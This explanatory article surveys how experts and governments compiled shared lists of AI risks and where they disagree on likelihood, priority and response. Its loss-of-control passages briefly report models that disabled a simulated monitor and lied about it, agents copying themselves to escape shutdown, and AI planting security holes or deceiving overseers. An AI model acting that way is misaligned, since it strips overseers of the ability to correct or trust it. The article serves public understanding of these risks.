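# Is there a consensus on AI risks? How experts and governments arrived at a shared list, and where they still disagree

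## What does it mean to say that experts and governments agree on AI risks?

Risks from artificial intelligence (AI) are the harms that AI systems cause, or might cause, to people and societies. Since 2023, governments, scientific panels and groups of researchers have published documents that identify similar risks. Many of these documents list discrimination, loss of privacy, disinformation, job losses, AI-assisted cyberattacks, biological weapons, and AI systems that people can no longer control. Some use the word "consensus" in their title or preface.

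Most of the concern is about general-purpose AI, meaning models and systems that can do many kinds of tasks. Examples include the large language models behind chatbots and AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step jobs on a computer with little supervision). The most capable general-purpose AI at a given time is called frontier AI. Over a billion people use conversational AI every week, according to the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026).

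In November 2023, at Bletchley Park in England, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union signed one such list, *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023). The summit also led to a series of scientific assessments. The latest, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), drew on more than 100 experts. Its senior advisers included Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, and Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton.

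In the second week of November 2026, Hinton and Narayanan publicly made very different cases. Hinton told an audience in Toronto that superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, is closer than expected and that we do not know how to keep it under control (Field, 2026, *'Sock puppets'*). The main speaker at the same event, the AI researcher Paul Christiano, spoke of "a high risk of an AI takeover" within three years (Wells, 2026, *Driverless*). He put the risk for the next year alone at about 10% (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*).

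That same week Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argued in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that the pace at which people and organisations change will limit AI's effects more than the pace of the technology will. They wanted policy to centre on society's resilience, meaning its capacity to absorb shocks. Kapoor and Bommasani had both been in the writing group of the report that Hinton advised. A week earlier Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, had complained that talk of doom was "stealing all the attention" from immediate threats (Mills, 2026, *AI doomsday hype is "stealing all the attention" from immediate threats*). The people in these disputes do not fall neatly into two camps, and McQue (2026), in *The AI safety debate is confusing*, described a range of competing voices and ideologies.

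The disagreement is mostly about how probable the worst outcomes are, what deserves attention now, and what anyone should do. It is less about whether a given risk exists, so people who disagree can still sign the same list. *AI as Normal Technology*, which Narayanan and Kapoor published with the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025, compares AI to electricity and the internet and rejects the picture of it as something like a separate species. But Narayanan, Kapoor and Bommasani also expect AI to keep improving quickly, and they take seriously the prospect that it will automate AI research.

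### Three groups of risk

Social harms are harms to people and institutions from the ordinary use or wide adoption of AI, such as discrimination, loss of privacy, disinformation, job loss and concentrated power. Writers, for example, have lost work even though nobody set out to hurt them. In a study that Bengio and colleagues cite, writing jobs on one online labour platform had fallen by 2% and writers' monthly earnings by 5.2% four months after ChatGPT came out.

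Extreme misuse is the deliberate use of AI to cause mass harm, especially through cyberattacks or chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The usual worry is that a chatbot could help someone with no training in biology make a dangerous pathogen. In 2025, several AI companies added safeguards to new models because their own tests could not rule this out.

Loss of control means that AI systems act against human instructions or interests and people cannot reliably stop or correct them. For example, an agent might copy itself onto other computers to escape a shutdown, and nobody could find the copies. Bengio and colleagues judged in February 2026 that the systems of the time lacked the abilities to cause a loss of control. Their evidence came from laboratories. In one experiment, researchers told models to reach a goal "at all costs", and some models disabled a simulated monitoring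 system and then made false statements about what they had done.

These groups overlap, and disinformation belongs in two of them. Machine-written articles that gradually wear down trust in the news are a social harm, while a hostile state using AI to set off a panic in wartime is much closer to extreme misuse. The governments at Bletchley also split the problem, putting deceptive content in their paragraph on the everyday effects of AI and listing disinformation with cybersecurity and biotechnology in their paragraph on frontier AI. Cyberattacks range just as widely, from a scam on one pensioner to an attack on a power grid.

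Other writers also group AI risks differently. Bengio and colleagues sort them by cause, into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. This puts blackmail with fake images in the same category as biological weapons, and loss of control in the same category as chatbots that make up facts. Documents can also use the same term for different risks. Bengio and colleagues use "systemic risks" to mean risks from the wide adoption of AI, such as effects on jobs, while EU law uses it to mean large-scale harm from the most capable models.

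### Four kinds of agreement

Experts and governments that agree on the list agree that each risk is real enough to be named and studied, which is a low bar. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024), the forerunner of the reports that Bengio chairs, defines a risk as the probability of a harm combined with its severity. To be comprehensive, it nonetheless includes some malicious uses that, on some of the evidence, "may currently not be serious risks at all". This is sensible for an overview, but it means that a risk can be listed without an estimate of its probability or severity.

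Agreement on likelihood means agreement on how probable a harm is and how severe it would be. There is no such agreement on loss of control. The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes some experts who thought it implausible, some who thought it likely, and some who gave it a modest likelihood but thought it deserved attention because it could be so severe. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) quotes that passage and concludes that experts lack consensus on the point. The same passage does report broad consensus that the AI of the day could not yet pose this risk. Experts also disagree about more familiar risks. Everyone lists job loss, but Bengio and colleagues found that some economists expect new jobs to offset the old, while others expect employment and wages to fall significantly.

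Agreement on priority means agreement on which risks should get attention, money and law first. Mollick's complaint is about priority, since he objects that one danger is getting too much of a limited supply of attention. Such differences can be matters of emphasis. In a United Nations (2026) press release on the first report of the UN's scientific panel, published in July 2026, co-chair Yoshua Bengio spoke of deceptive AI behaviour and of catastrophic harm that science cannot rule out. His co-chair, Maria Ressa, mainly argued that the forces driving AI forward are not the ones that will deliver its benefits, though she too counted "our species" among the things at risk.

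Agreement on response means agreement on what should be done and by whom. People can agree on the stakes and still disagree on the response. Kapoor and colleagues point out that many heads of AI companies and some of the industry's strongest critics agree that superintelligence will transform society whatever stands in its way, yet the companies keep building and the critics want to slow them down. Governments at Bletchley left room for different responses when they recognised that their approaches "may differ based on national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks".

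### An invented example

Suppose three experts, Ahmed, Berg and Costa, all accept that five risks are real. Each expert estimates how likely each risk is to seriously harm at least a million people within ten years, and ranks the five in the order they should get public money. The figures are made up.

| Risk | Ahmed | Berg | Costa | Average probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | 90%, ranked 1st | 60%, ranked 5th | 75%, ranked 3rd | 75% |
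| Job loss | 70%, ranked 2nd | 80%, ranked 4th | 30%, ranked 5th | 60% |
| Disinformation | 60%, ranked 3rd | 45%, ranked 3rd | 60%, ranked 2nd | 55% |
| Biological attack | 2%, ranked 4th | 20%, ranked 2nd | 8%, ranked 1st | 10% |
| Loss of control | 1%, ranked 5th | 40%, ranked 1st | 4%, ranked 4th | 15% |

Ahmed's ranking is the reverse of Berg's. Berg thinks job loss is twice as likely as loss of control but ranks it lower, because in Berg's view the worst case for job loss is about a million lost jobs, while loss of control could end up killing everyone.

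All three can sign a joint statement that "AI poses five serious risks that call for urgent attention" without changing any of their numbers. A newspaper could then fairly report that the experts are unanimous.

The mean of the three probabilities for loss of control is 15%, but none of the three people believes that figure. Ahmed's estimate is fifteen times lower, and Berg's is more than twice as high. The median, the middle one of the three answers, is 4%. Someone writing up the survey could correctly summarize the answers with either number.

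Then take a vote. Asked which risk comes first, the experts split three ways, with one vote each for discrimination, loss of control and biological attack. If they vote on the risks in pairs instead, Ahmed and Berg cancel each other out every time and Costa decides. Biological attack wins, although it has the lowest average probability in the table, and the "group ranking" is simply Costa's opinion. (Averaging the ranks gives the same order, for the same reason.)

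More evidence would resolve only some of their disagreements. Suppose all three came to accept the average probabilities and agreed on how bad each harm would be. Ahmed might still put discrimination first, because it is hurting people now and auditors know how to look for it, while Berg might still put irreversible harms first. Even if they all ranked biological attack first, Ahmed could want companies that sell synthetic DNA to check their customers, while Berg wants a halt to the training of larger models and Costa wants vaccine factories. Conversely, Ahmed and Berg might campaign for the same law, such as one requiring AI companies to report serious incidents, with different risks in mind.

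### Four ways to produce or measure agreement

People can show agreement by signing a finished text, as hundreds of researchers and company heads did in May 2023. The one-sentence statement, from the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organisation in San Francisco, said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Readers can tell from the signatures who was willing to endorse those words publicly, but not how likely each signatory thought extinction was or what they would have written unprompted. They also cannot tell who declined to sign.

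Governments usually negotiate a text instead, which shows what every party could accept but not who wanted it stronger or weaker. *Foundations of Scientific Consensus for International Cooperation* (Velasco, Fournier-Tombs and colleagues, 2025) describes the fullest version of this method, used at the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, where 195 governments approve the summary for policymakers line by line. This wins political support but also lets governments influence what the summary stresses or softens. The choice of verbs in such texts matters, and later paraphrases can change the emphasis. The UK government's press release on Bletchley ranked the risks more sharply than the Declaration did. It said countries "agreed" that frontier AI may pose substantial risks and "noted" risks such as bias and privacy. In the Declaration, the signatories said they were "especially concerned"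 about the frontier risks, but they also called human rights, bias and privacy "critically important" and affirmed the urgency of dealing with them.

An appointed panel of experts can draft a report from the research, as the UN panel and Bengio's team do. A report has room to describe disagreement, unlike a one-sentence statement, so it can show what the group thinks the evidence supports and where they think the evidence is insufficient. But readers cannot tell from it what any one member believes. The UN panel's members need not endorse every point in their report, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* includes a notice that it does not necessarily represent the views of any individual who worked on it. Hinton and Narayanan could therefore both advise on the 2026 report and continue to disagree without either being inconsistent.

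The remaining way is to survey individuals. A survey shows the spread of opinion, including views that nobody would sign in public, but it doesn't commit anyone to anything, and its results depend heavily on who replies and how the questions are worded. (A Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds and may revise their answers after seeing one another's reasons, lies between a survey and a panel.) When a University College London team asked AI researchers what worried them most, 3% named a threat to human existence from out-of-control AI, as Karanam reports, and no single topic dominated. But the question covered only the biggest worry, so a researcher who gave such a catastrophe a one-in-ten chance and worried more about misuse would have been counted in the other 97%.

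## How did experts come to put social harms and extreme misuse on one list?

Before 2023, researchers who studied AI-assisted attacks and researchers who studied biased or unreliable AI mostly wrote separate reports. Two of those reports, from 2018 and 2021, together cover most of the risks on the lists that governments now sign. Each leaves out much of what the other covers, and both largely set aside loss of control.

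### The two source texts

In *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018) sorted AI-assisted attacks into digital, physical and political ones. Their main worry about digital attacks was that AI would let criminals send convincing, personalised emails to millions of people. Without AI, criminals had to research each person they wanted to fool this way, so they could send crude messages to millions or good ones to a few. AI could do both the research and the writing. The physical attacks involved drones and hijacked driverless cars, and the political ones involved mass surveillance, targeted propaganda and faked video.

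The 26 authors considered only technology that existed or was plausible within five years, and only cases where someone uses AI to undermine someone else's security. That ruled out mass unemployment, accidents, and developers who neglect safety because they are racing one another. It also ruled out algorithmic bias, which they thought had already received more attention than deliberate attacks. They called unemployment and the race between developers "real, important, and urgent", so they were dividing up the work rather than dismissing other risks. Even within these limits, they reported "many disagreements" among themselves.

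The 2021 report starts from the technology. Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2021), in *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models*, a team at the AI company DeepMind, listed 21 risks in six areas:

- discrimination and toxic language
- leaks of private information
- false information
- malicious uses
- harms from treating a chatbot as if it were human
- wider effects on jobs, the environment and unequal access

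They marked each risk as "observed" or "anticipated". They classed false information as observed, but all four malicious uses (disinformation, fraud, code for cyberattacks or weapons, and surveillance) as only anticipated. To illustrate the risk of harmful code, they invented a user who asks for a virus to attack the computers of the Panama Canal Authority and gets working code.

Weidinger and colleagues had read work in AI safety as well as AI ethics, linguistics, and race and gender studies. But they excluded any risk that depended on capabilities several years away, and they explicitly excluded superintelligence.

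Disinformation, surveillance, fraud and cyberattacks therefore appear in both texts, while bias and job loss appear only in the second. The examples in the 2018 summary don't include biological weapons, which such lists now usually include. The only weapons in the 2021 taxonomy are ones that run on computer code.

*The AI risk repository* (2024), a database of AI risks hosted at MIT, used a later version of the 2021 taxonomy as its starting framework, partly because it was among the most cited and partly because its categories often appeared in other people's lists. That later version listed cheaper disinformation as an "observed" risk rather than an "anticipated" one, as it had been in 2021.

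### A letter that cited both sides

The two literatures came together publicly in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute called on all AI companies to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, had helped pay for the 2018 report.

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) centres on four questions: whether we should let machines flood our information channels with propaganda, automate away all the jobs, develop nonhuman minds that might replace us, and risk losing control of our civilisation. The first two concern social harms, and the last two belong to the literature on superintelligence. The first footnote also mixes the two, citing Weidinger and colleagues and another 2021 paper critical of large language models, "On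 the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", alongside the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*.

Goudarzi (2023) reported that more than 1,000 researchers and technology leaders had signed the letter at first, and the count eventually reached 31,810. According to the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), its staff wrote the letter after consulting Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the heads of several organisations, and the other signatories first heard of it when asked to sign. The staff also acknowledged that not all signatories agreed with them "a hundred percent", and that somebody had maliciously added false names.

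Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023), whose paper "Stochastic Parrots" the letter had cited, replied on 31 March in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*. They supported some of the letter's proposals, such as watermarks on machine-made media, but wrote that it "addresses none of the ongoing harms". The harms they named were the exploitation of workers together with "massive data theft", the explosion of synthetic media, and the concentration of power in a few hands. They wanted laws that make companies disclose their training data and hold them accountable for what their products do.

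"None" is too strong, because the letter's first question is about propaganda, and the watermarks that Gebru and colleagues welcomed are meant to deal with fake media. They were more accurate about whom the letter left out. Their reply mentions artists whose work companies have taken, gig workers who struggle to pay their bills, and people with post-traumatic stress from filtering the output of AI systems. The letter mentions none of them and is about what might happen to "us". The dispute was over which harms should come first. Margaret Mitchell, one of the four who wrote the reply, said in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that the letter "asserts a set of priorities".

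The institute responded with a longer list of harms. In FAQs first posted on the same day as the reply, its staff named discrimination, misinformation, concentrated economic power, effects on labour, weaponisation and environmental damage as present harms, and wrote that these and the dangers of more powerful AI "are not mutually exclusive challenges". They also included biochemical weapons, citing a 2022 experiment in which researchers used a drug-design model to design poisons. In October 2023 the institute and the campaign group Encode Justice published another letter, with "Both Present Harms and Emerging Threats" in its title. The timing suggests that the criticism had an effect, though the institute had worked on some of these issues before. The question of which harms should come first remained open.

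### Why one sentence was enough

Two months after the pause letter, the Center for AI Safety published its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, which put extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Its preamble explains that people were discussing "a broad spectrum of important and urgent risks" but found it hard to voice concern about the most severe. The center's director, Dan Hendrycks, told the *New York Times* that the organisers kept it short to unite experts who might disagree on specifics, according to HOLO's *AI Poses Extinction Risk, Industry Leaders Warn in Open Letter*.

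The three invented experts of the previous section, Ahmed, Berg and Costa, each put the same five risks in a different order. If he had circulated a ranked list instead, at most one of them could have signed it. Agreement is no easier in a larger group. Signing a ranking of five risks means accepting four comparisons: the first is above the second, the second above the third, and so on. If 70% of experts accepted each comparison, and their doubts were unrelated, only about 24% could sign the whole ranking.

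The center's sentence compares extinction from AI only with two dangers that have nothing to do with AI. Even that comparison is loose, since "alongside" doesn't mean "equal to". So someone who thinks discrimination is the most urgent problem in AI can sign it without contradiction.

A little over 350 people had signed the sentence when it came out, far fewer than had signed the much longer pause letter in its first days. Staff at the Center for AI Safety checked each signatory by email or personal contact. This time the signatories included the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, who appear at the top of the list in the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). The release also notes that Meta's leaders had not signed. The Future of Life Institute had asked companies like these to stop work in March, but the May sentence contained no specific request.

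The press release went further than the signed sentence. Its headline put the risk of extinction from AI "on Scale with Nuclear War", and its second paragraph described the coalition as "establishing" that risk as one of the world's most important problems. The signatures showed only that prominent people were worried, though that was news in 2023. In the same release, Hendrycks spoke of "immediate AI risks like malicious use, misinformation, and disempowerment", so reporters had a broader list of risks, although the signed sentence did not include it.

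### The paper that joined the lists

*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023) tried to explain what discrimination has to do with extinction, which a single sentence has no room to do. Its 25 authors included three winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, as well as the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, the historian Yuval Noah Harari and several scholars at Chinese universities. They posted the paper in October 2023, and *Science* published it in May 2024.

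The paper's section on societal risks opens by covering most of the shared list. Advanced AI could "amplify social injustice, erode social stability" and weaken people's shared sense of reality. It could help criminals and terrorists act on a large scale. In the hands of a few powerful actors, it could entrench inequality or bring automated warfare, mass manipulation and pervasive surveillance.

The next paragraph supplies the link. Companies are building autonomous AI, meaning systems that pursue goals and act in the world, and the authors thought this could make all those harms worse and add new ones. From there they argued step by step towards loss of control:

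1. An autonomous system may end up with goals nobody wanted, because someone gave it bad ones on purpose or because the reward signal used in training did not fully capture what its developers meant.
2. People may then be unable to stop it. It could win their trust, acquire money, copy itself across servers as computer worms do, or plant security holes in software that it helps to write.
3. It may not need to do any of this. If AI becomes cheaper and faster than human workers, companies, governments and armies that insist on checking its decisions may lose out to those that don't, so people could hand over control bit by bit.

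The authors warned that this path could end in a large loss of life and "the marginalization or extinction of humanity". They also wrote that misinformation and algorithmic discrimination were "already evident today". Addressing ongoing and emerging harms was "not a question of either/or", they argued, because the two "often share similar mechanisms, patterns, and solutions".

The argument depends heavily on that last claim, but the paper offers little support for it beyond a citation. The claim is plausible for some harms. An auditor with full access to a model could look for both racial bias and skill at hacking, and a law on reporting incidents could cover both. It is harder to see how testing frontier models would help the underpaid workers mentioned in the Stochastic Parrots reply.

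The proposals themselves focus mostly on extreme risks. Bengio and colleagues listed nine areas of research, and only one, on inclusive development, is mainly about bias and the values of the people AI affects. They wanted the few most powerful systems to get the closest scrutiny.

They called on large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. By their estimate, only 1–3% of AI publications dealt with safety at the time. They wanted governments to require incident reporting, protect whistleblowers and give outside auditors access from the start of a model's development. Developers would have to make a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system's risks stay within acceptable limits, as aircraft makers already do. They also wanted governments to be ready to license the development of exceptionally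 capable systems and, if necessary, halt it. Until such laws existed, companies should publish "if-then" commitments, which state what they will do if a model is found to have a specified dangerous ability.

Several of these measures are designed for people who disagree about how AI will develop. A rule that takes effect only when AI reaches a certain capability imposes little burden if that never happens, so people who expect slow progress can support it as easily as those who expect fast progress. The authors made the same point about safety cases, which are easier to make for weak systems. Conditional rules let people agree on a response without first agreeing on how likely it is to be needed, which a flat six-month pause did not. Some disagreement remains, because someone still has to decide where the threshold lies and who checks it.

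The paper's abstract describes it as a "short consensus paper" but also acknowledges "a lack of consensus" about how exactly extreme risks arise and how to manage them. The 25 people who wrote it had agreed on a text, although the field as a whole had not reached agreement on those questions.

### One demand, many worries

Later statements mostly kept the mixed list as background to a single demand, which people were asked to support.

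Chinese and Western scientists took an early step in March 2024 at the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of joint meetings. Their *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) calls on governments to enforce limits on AI through domestic regulation and international cooperation.

The idea reached a wider audience on 22 September 2025, when the journalist and Nobel laureate Maria Ressa announced the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* at the United Nations. CeSIA (2025), a French AI safety centre, was one of the organisers. More than 200 prominent people had signed at the launch, according to The Star's *Scientists urge global AI 'red lines' as leaders gather at UN*, and the total has since passed 300. A single sentence of the call includes engineered pandemics, disinformation, the manipulation of children, mass unemployment and "systematic human rights violations".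 The signatories demand that governments agree on red lines, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026.

The call does not specify which red lines it wants. The organisers offer examples, such as bans on giving AI authority to launch nuclear weapons and on using it for mass surveillance, but stress that the campaign endorses none in particular. They describe red lines as "the lowest common denominator on which states can agree". This helps to explain how Kate Crawford, known for her work on the social costs of AI, and Hendrycks could both sign. Signatories who mainly fear surveillance and those who mainly fear pandemics can support the same call for a treaty, though they may disagree over its terms once it is drafted.

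A month later, the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that it will be done safely and "strong public buy-in". Its context paragraph again puts a mixed list of risks before the demand, from economic obsolescence and lost civil liberties to human extinction. The statement brought in people who agree on little else, including Steve Bannon, Susan Rice and the Duke of Sussex. Tens of thousands of members of the public also signed, and the institute's website later showed 134,015 signatures.

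Signatories still read the sentence differently. The institute's release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), quoted Max Tegmark, the institute's president, as saying that "experts want to ban it". It also quoted Russell, who had signed, as saying that it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. In *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, another signatory, Zvi, wanted the risk of everyone dying to be very low, though not zero, before anyone went ahead, but the statement sets no figure for that risk.

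Scientists have found it easier to agree on research than on law. The 2025 Singapore Consensus sorted research problems into three groups: assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, and controlling those systems after release. The second edition, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), published in July 2026, added a fourth group, societal resilience, because growing misuse had shown that prevention alone was not enough. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed to it, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Alibaba and Huawei. Half of the 14-member steering committee had co-written the *Science* paper.

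The new edition lists biological weapons, sexual abuse images, harm to users' mental health and loss of control together as research areas. Its coverage of the economy concerns whether AI agents work reliably, not whose jobs they might take. Its "priorities" are problems for scientists to work on, not a ranking of the risks society should deal with first, and it describes itself as "not a policy document". Agreement came fairly easily, according to the text, because sharing this kind of research serves everyone "at little to no competitive cost".

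Also in July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Instead of a mixed list, it addresses a single danger, that AI may soon automate AI research and that capabilities may then advance faster than anyone can understand or control them. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" this work, but did not say that anyone should slow it down yet. The chief scientist of Meta AI signed, although Meta's leaders had not signed the extinction statement three years earlier. Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, who co-wrote the 2018 report on attackers, also signed, as did Laura Weidinger, the lead author of the 2021 taxonomy.

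The table sets out what the main texts contain, using the four kinds of agreement.

| Text | List of risks | Likelihood | Priority | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brundage and colleagues, 2018 | Deliberate attacks | Plausible within five years | No ranking against other risks | Research and policy advice |
| Weidinger and colleagues, 2021 | 21 risks, mostly social harms | "Observed" or "anticipated" | No ranking | Possible remedies |
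| Future of Life Institute, pause letter, 2023 | Mixed, as four questions | Not stated | Systems beyond GPT-4 | Six-month pause, new regulation |
| Gebru and colleagues, 2023 | Present social harms | Already happening | Present harms first | Transparency and accountability laws |
| Center for AI Safety, 2023 | Extinction only | Not stated | Alongside pandemics and nuclear war | "Mitigating", no method given |
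| Bengio and colleagues, 2023 | Mixed | Possible, no figure | Frontier systems | Detailed programme |
| *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, 2025 | Mixed | "Could" happen soon | "Universally unacceptable" risks | Treaty-style limits, content left open |
| Future of Life Institute, superintelligence, 2025 | Mixed, in the preamble | Not stated | Superintelligence | Conditional prohibition |
| Casper and Mindermann, 2026 | Mixed | No overall estimate | Research topics only | Research, no policy |
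| *Pacing the Frontier*, 2026 | Runaway AI research | "A real risk" | Automated AI research | Tools for slowing down |

The likelihood column has the least in it, and none of the open letters includes a probability. The personal comments under *Pacing the Frontier* suggest why. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wrote of "the possible need for coordination mechanisms". Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that the world was in "a deadly race" and that people must coordinate to slow it down in order to survive. Both could sign a statement that said "a real risk", but one of them would probably not have signed if the organisers had replaced those words with a percentage.

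## How did governments come to sign declarations with the same list?

Governments have signed a declaration at each of the four AI summits held since 2023, but only the first two declarations contain anything like the shared list of risks. The Bletchley signatories wrote most of the list in November 2023, and ministers in Seoul added chemical and biological weapons and AI's environmental footprint six months later. In Paris in February 2025, governments kept a few of the social harms and none of the extreme risks. More governments signed the New Delhi declaration in February 2026 than any earlier one, but it does not contain the words "risk", "harm" or "safety".

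### What governments signed

The 28 countries and the EU that signed the Bletchley Declaration gave their strongest warning about frontier AI. They saw potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm", either through deliberate misuse or through "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". They were most worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology, though they did not mention weapons. Their social concerns included bias, privacy and deceptive content. They addressed jobs only indirectly, by listing employment among the areas of daily life where AI poses significant risks, and they mentioned the climate only as something AI might help with.

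The governments committed themselves to very little, and none had to change a law. They resolved to "identify, understand and as appropriate act" on frontier risks, to support a network of safety research, and to meet again in 2024. They also encouraged companies to be open about their plans for handling dangerous capabilities. The summit led to the scientific report chaired by Bengio.

The Seoul summit produced two main texts. On 21 May 2024 the leaders of ten countries and the EU signed the *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (UK government, 2024). They promised to support AI safety institutes and attached a statement of intent on safety science, but they referred only to a "broad range of risks". They also called safety, innovation and inclusivity "inter-related goals", so the shift in emphasis usually associated with Paris had already begun.

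At a meeting of ministers the next day, 27 countries and the EU signed the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), which describes the extreme risks more precisely than any other summit text. They recognised that a frontier model could help non-state groups make chemical or biological weapons, and that a model might evade human oversight by getting round safeguards, deceiving people, or copying and adapting itself without permission. China, which had signed at Bletchley, is not among the signatories, and neither are Brazil and Ireland.

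The ministers also planned to identify thresholds at which a model's risks would be severe unless someone reduced them, and hoped to have proposals ready before the next summit. The statement that governments adopted in Paris nine months later does not mention thresholds.

France and India chaired the Paris summit together. Business Standard (2025) counted 58 countries among the signatories, plus the EU and the African Union, while The Week's *88 countries organisations adopt New Delhi Declaration* (2026) gave the total as 61 and included China. The *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet*, available in a near-final version (Council of the European Union, 2025), lists as priorities access to AI, trustworthiness, innovation without market concentration, work, sustainability and international coordination. Governments welcomed an observatory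 for AI's energy use and wanted a network of observatories to study the job market. The word "risks" appears once, in a promise to keep addressing those that AI poses to "information integrity", a common diplomatic term for the problem of disinformation. On safety, signatories only praised the work of the previous two summits.

A footnote limits the Paris statement to civilian AI, "in line with the approach of previous Summits". This civilian scope is why the summit lists leave out autonomous weapons.

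The declaration of the AI Impact Summit (2026) in New Delhi is mostly about spreading the benefits of AI, in seven themes that the Indian hosts called chakras. It also includes concerns about AI's demand for energy and natural resources and supports retraining workers. Its closest reference to an extreme risk is a remark that deepening understanding of "the potential security aspects remains important". The declaration uses the word "voluntary" ten times, and in it governments "take note" of seven initiatives and documents, from a charter on access to AI to a playbook on infrastructure.

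The published list has 89 endorsers: 87 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund. They include the United States and China, Russia and Ukraine, and Iran and Israel. (The Week counted 88, and Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) gives 91, perhaps because some joined late.)

The table compares the four summits, treating the two Seoul texts as one. "Named" means governments treated the subject as a risk or an impact to deal with. "Implied" means they touched on it only indirectly, for example by promoting retraining. Catch-all phrases such as "the full spectrum of AI risks" do not count.

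| Risk | Bletchley, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | Paris, 2025 | New Delhi, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias | Named | Implied | Implied | Absent |
| Privacy | Named | Named | Absent | Absent |
| Disinformation | Named | Absent | Named | Absent |
| Labour | Implied | Implied | Named | Implied |
| Environment | Absent | Named | Named | Named |
| Cyber | Named | Implied | Absent | Implied |
| CBRN | Implied (biotechnology) | Named (chemical, biological) | Absent | Absent |
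| Loss of control | Named | Named | Absent | Absent |

Some of these entries are judgement calls. For instance, the Seoul and New Delhi texts cover the security of AI systems rather than attacks that use AI, so a stricter reader could mark cyber as absent in both.

Even so, no risk is named in the texts of all four summits, and only labour is mentioned in all four in some form. The texts suggest that the shift away from frontier risks came in Paris, a year before New Delhi. The Week placed it later, describing the first three summits as focused on frontier risks and New Delhi as the one that widened the view to development. By New Delhi, bias, privacy and human rights had also disappeared from the text, so governments don't seem to have simply replaced extreme risks with social harms.

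### How negotiation makes a list longer and weaker

When every government has to accept a text, a government that wants another concern included is easy to satisfy. The others give up little by adding a phrase, and if they refuse, that government may not sign. Agreeing on a ranking of the concerns would be much harder, as it would have been for the people who signed the open letters.

The Bletchley declaration looks like the result of this kind of bargaining. It has a clause on helping developing countries build AI capacity, one on "pro-innovation" regulation, and one on human rights and fairness. Countries such as India and Kenya may have wanted the first, and Britain the second, but the declaration does not show who proposed what.

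If a government objects to a phrase, the others can often keep it by choosing a weaker verb. Governments that "resolve" to do something have at least stated an intention, while those that "recognise" a risk only accept that it exists. "Take note of" is weaker still. The UN General Assembly decided in 2001 that the phrase expresses neither approval nor disapproval. Negotiators can also keep a strong verb and attach a condition, such as "as appropriate" or "where appropriate", which together occur five times in the Bletchley text.

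In one sentence on AI agents, the Seoul ministers noted the importance of "gathering further empirical data" and acknowledged "the necessity of preventing the misuse or misalignment" of such systems. This reads like a compromise between countries that wanted more evidence and countries that wanted action, though that is an inference.

The drafting of the Paris statement is better documented. According to the Council of the European Union's *Endorsement of the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial intelligence* (2025), the European Commission showed drafts to member states' delegations on 14, 21 and 31 January 2025, invited written comments, and revised the text to reflect them. The Council's *End of Written Procedure* (2025) shows that all the delegations had approved the text by the evening of 6 February.

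The statement was still changing after that. In the version dated 7 February, the signatories claimed to have "worked towards a mapping of existing areas of AI governance". In the version adopted four days later, they only took note of discussions in other forums. Another passage may also have been weakened. Asians in Tech's *Pledge for a Trustworthy AI in the World of Work* reproduces a version in which governments want to "close all digital divides", whereas in the adopted statement they want to "bridge" them. If the reproduced version was an earlier draft, which seems likely but is unconfirmed, negotiators replaced an impossible promise with one too vague for anyone to show it had been broken.

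Negotiators had finished the New Delhi declaration before the leaders arrived. The Council of the European Union's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026) contains a revised draft, dated 10 February, that differs from the final text mainly in its spelling and its blank spaces for the countries' names. The speeches at the summit therefore had almost no influence on what governments endorsed.

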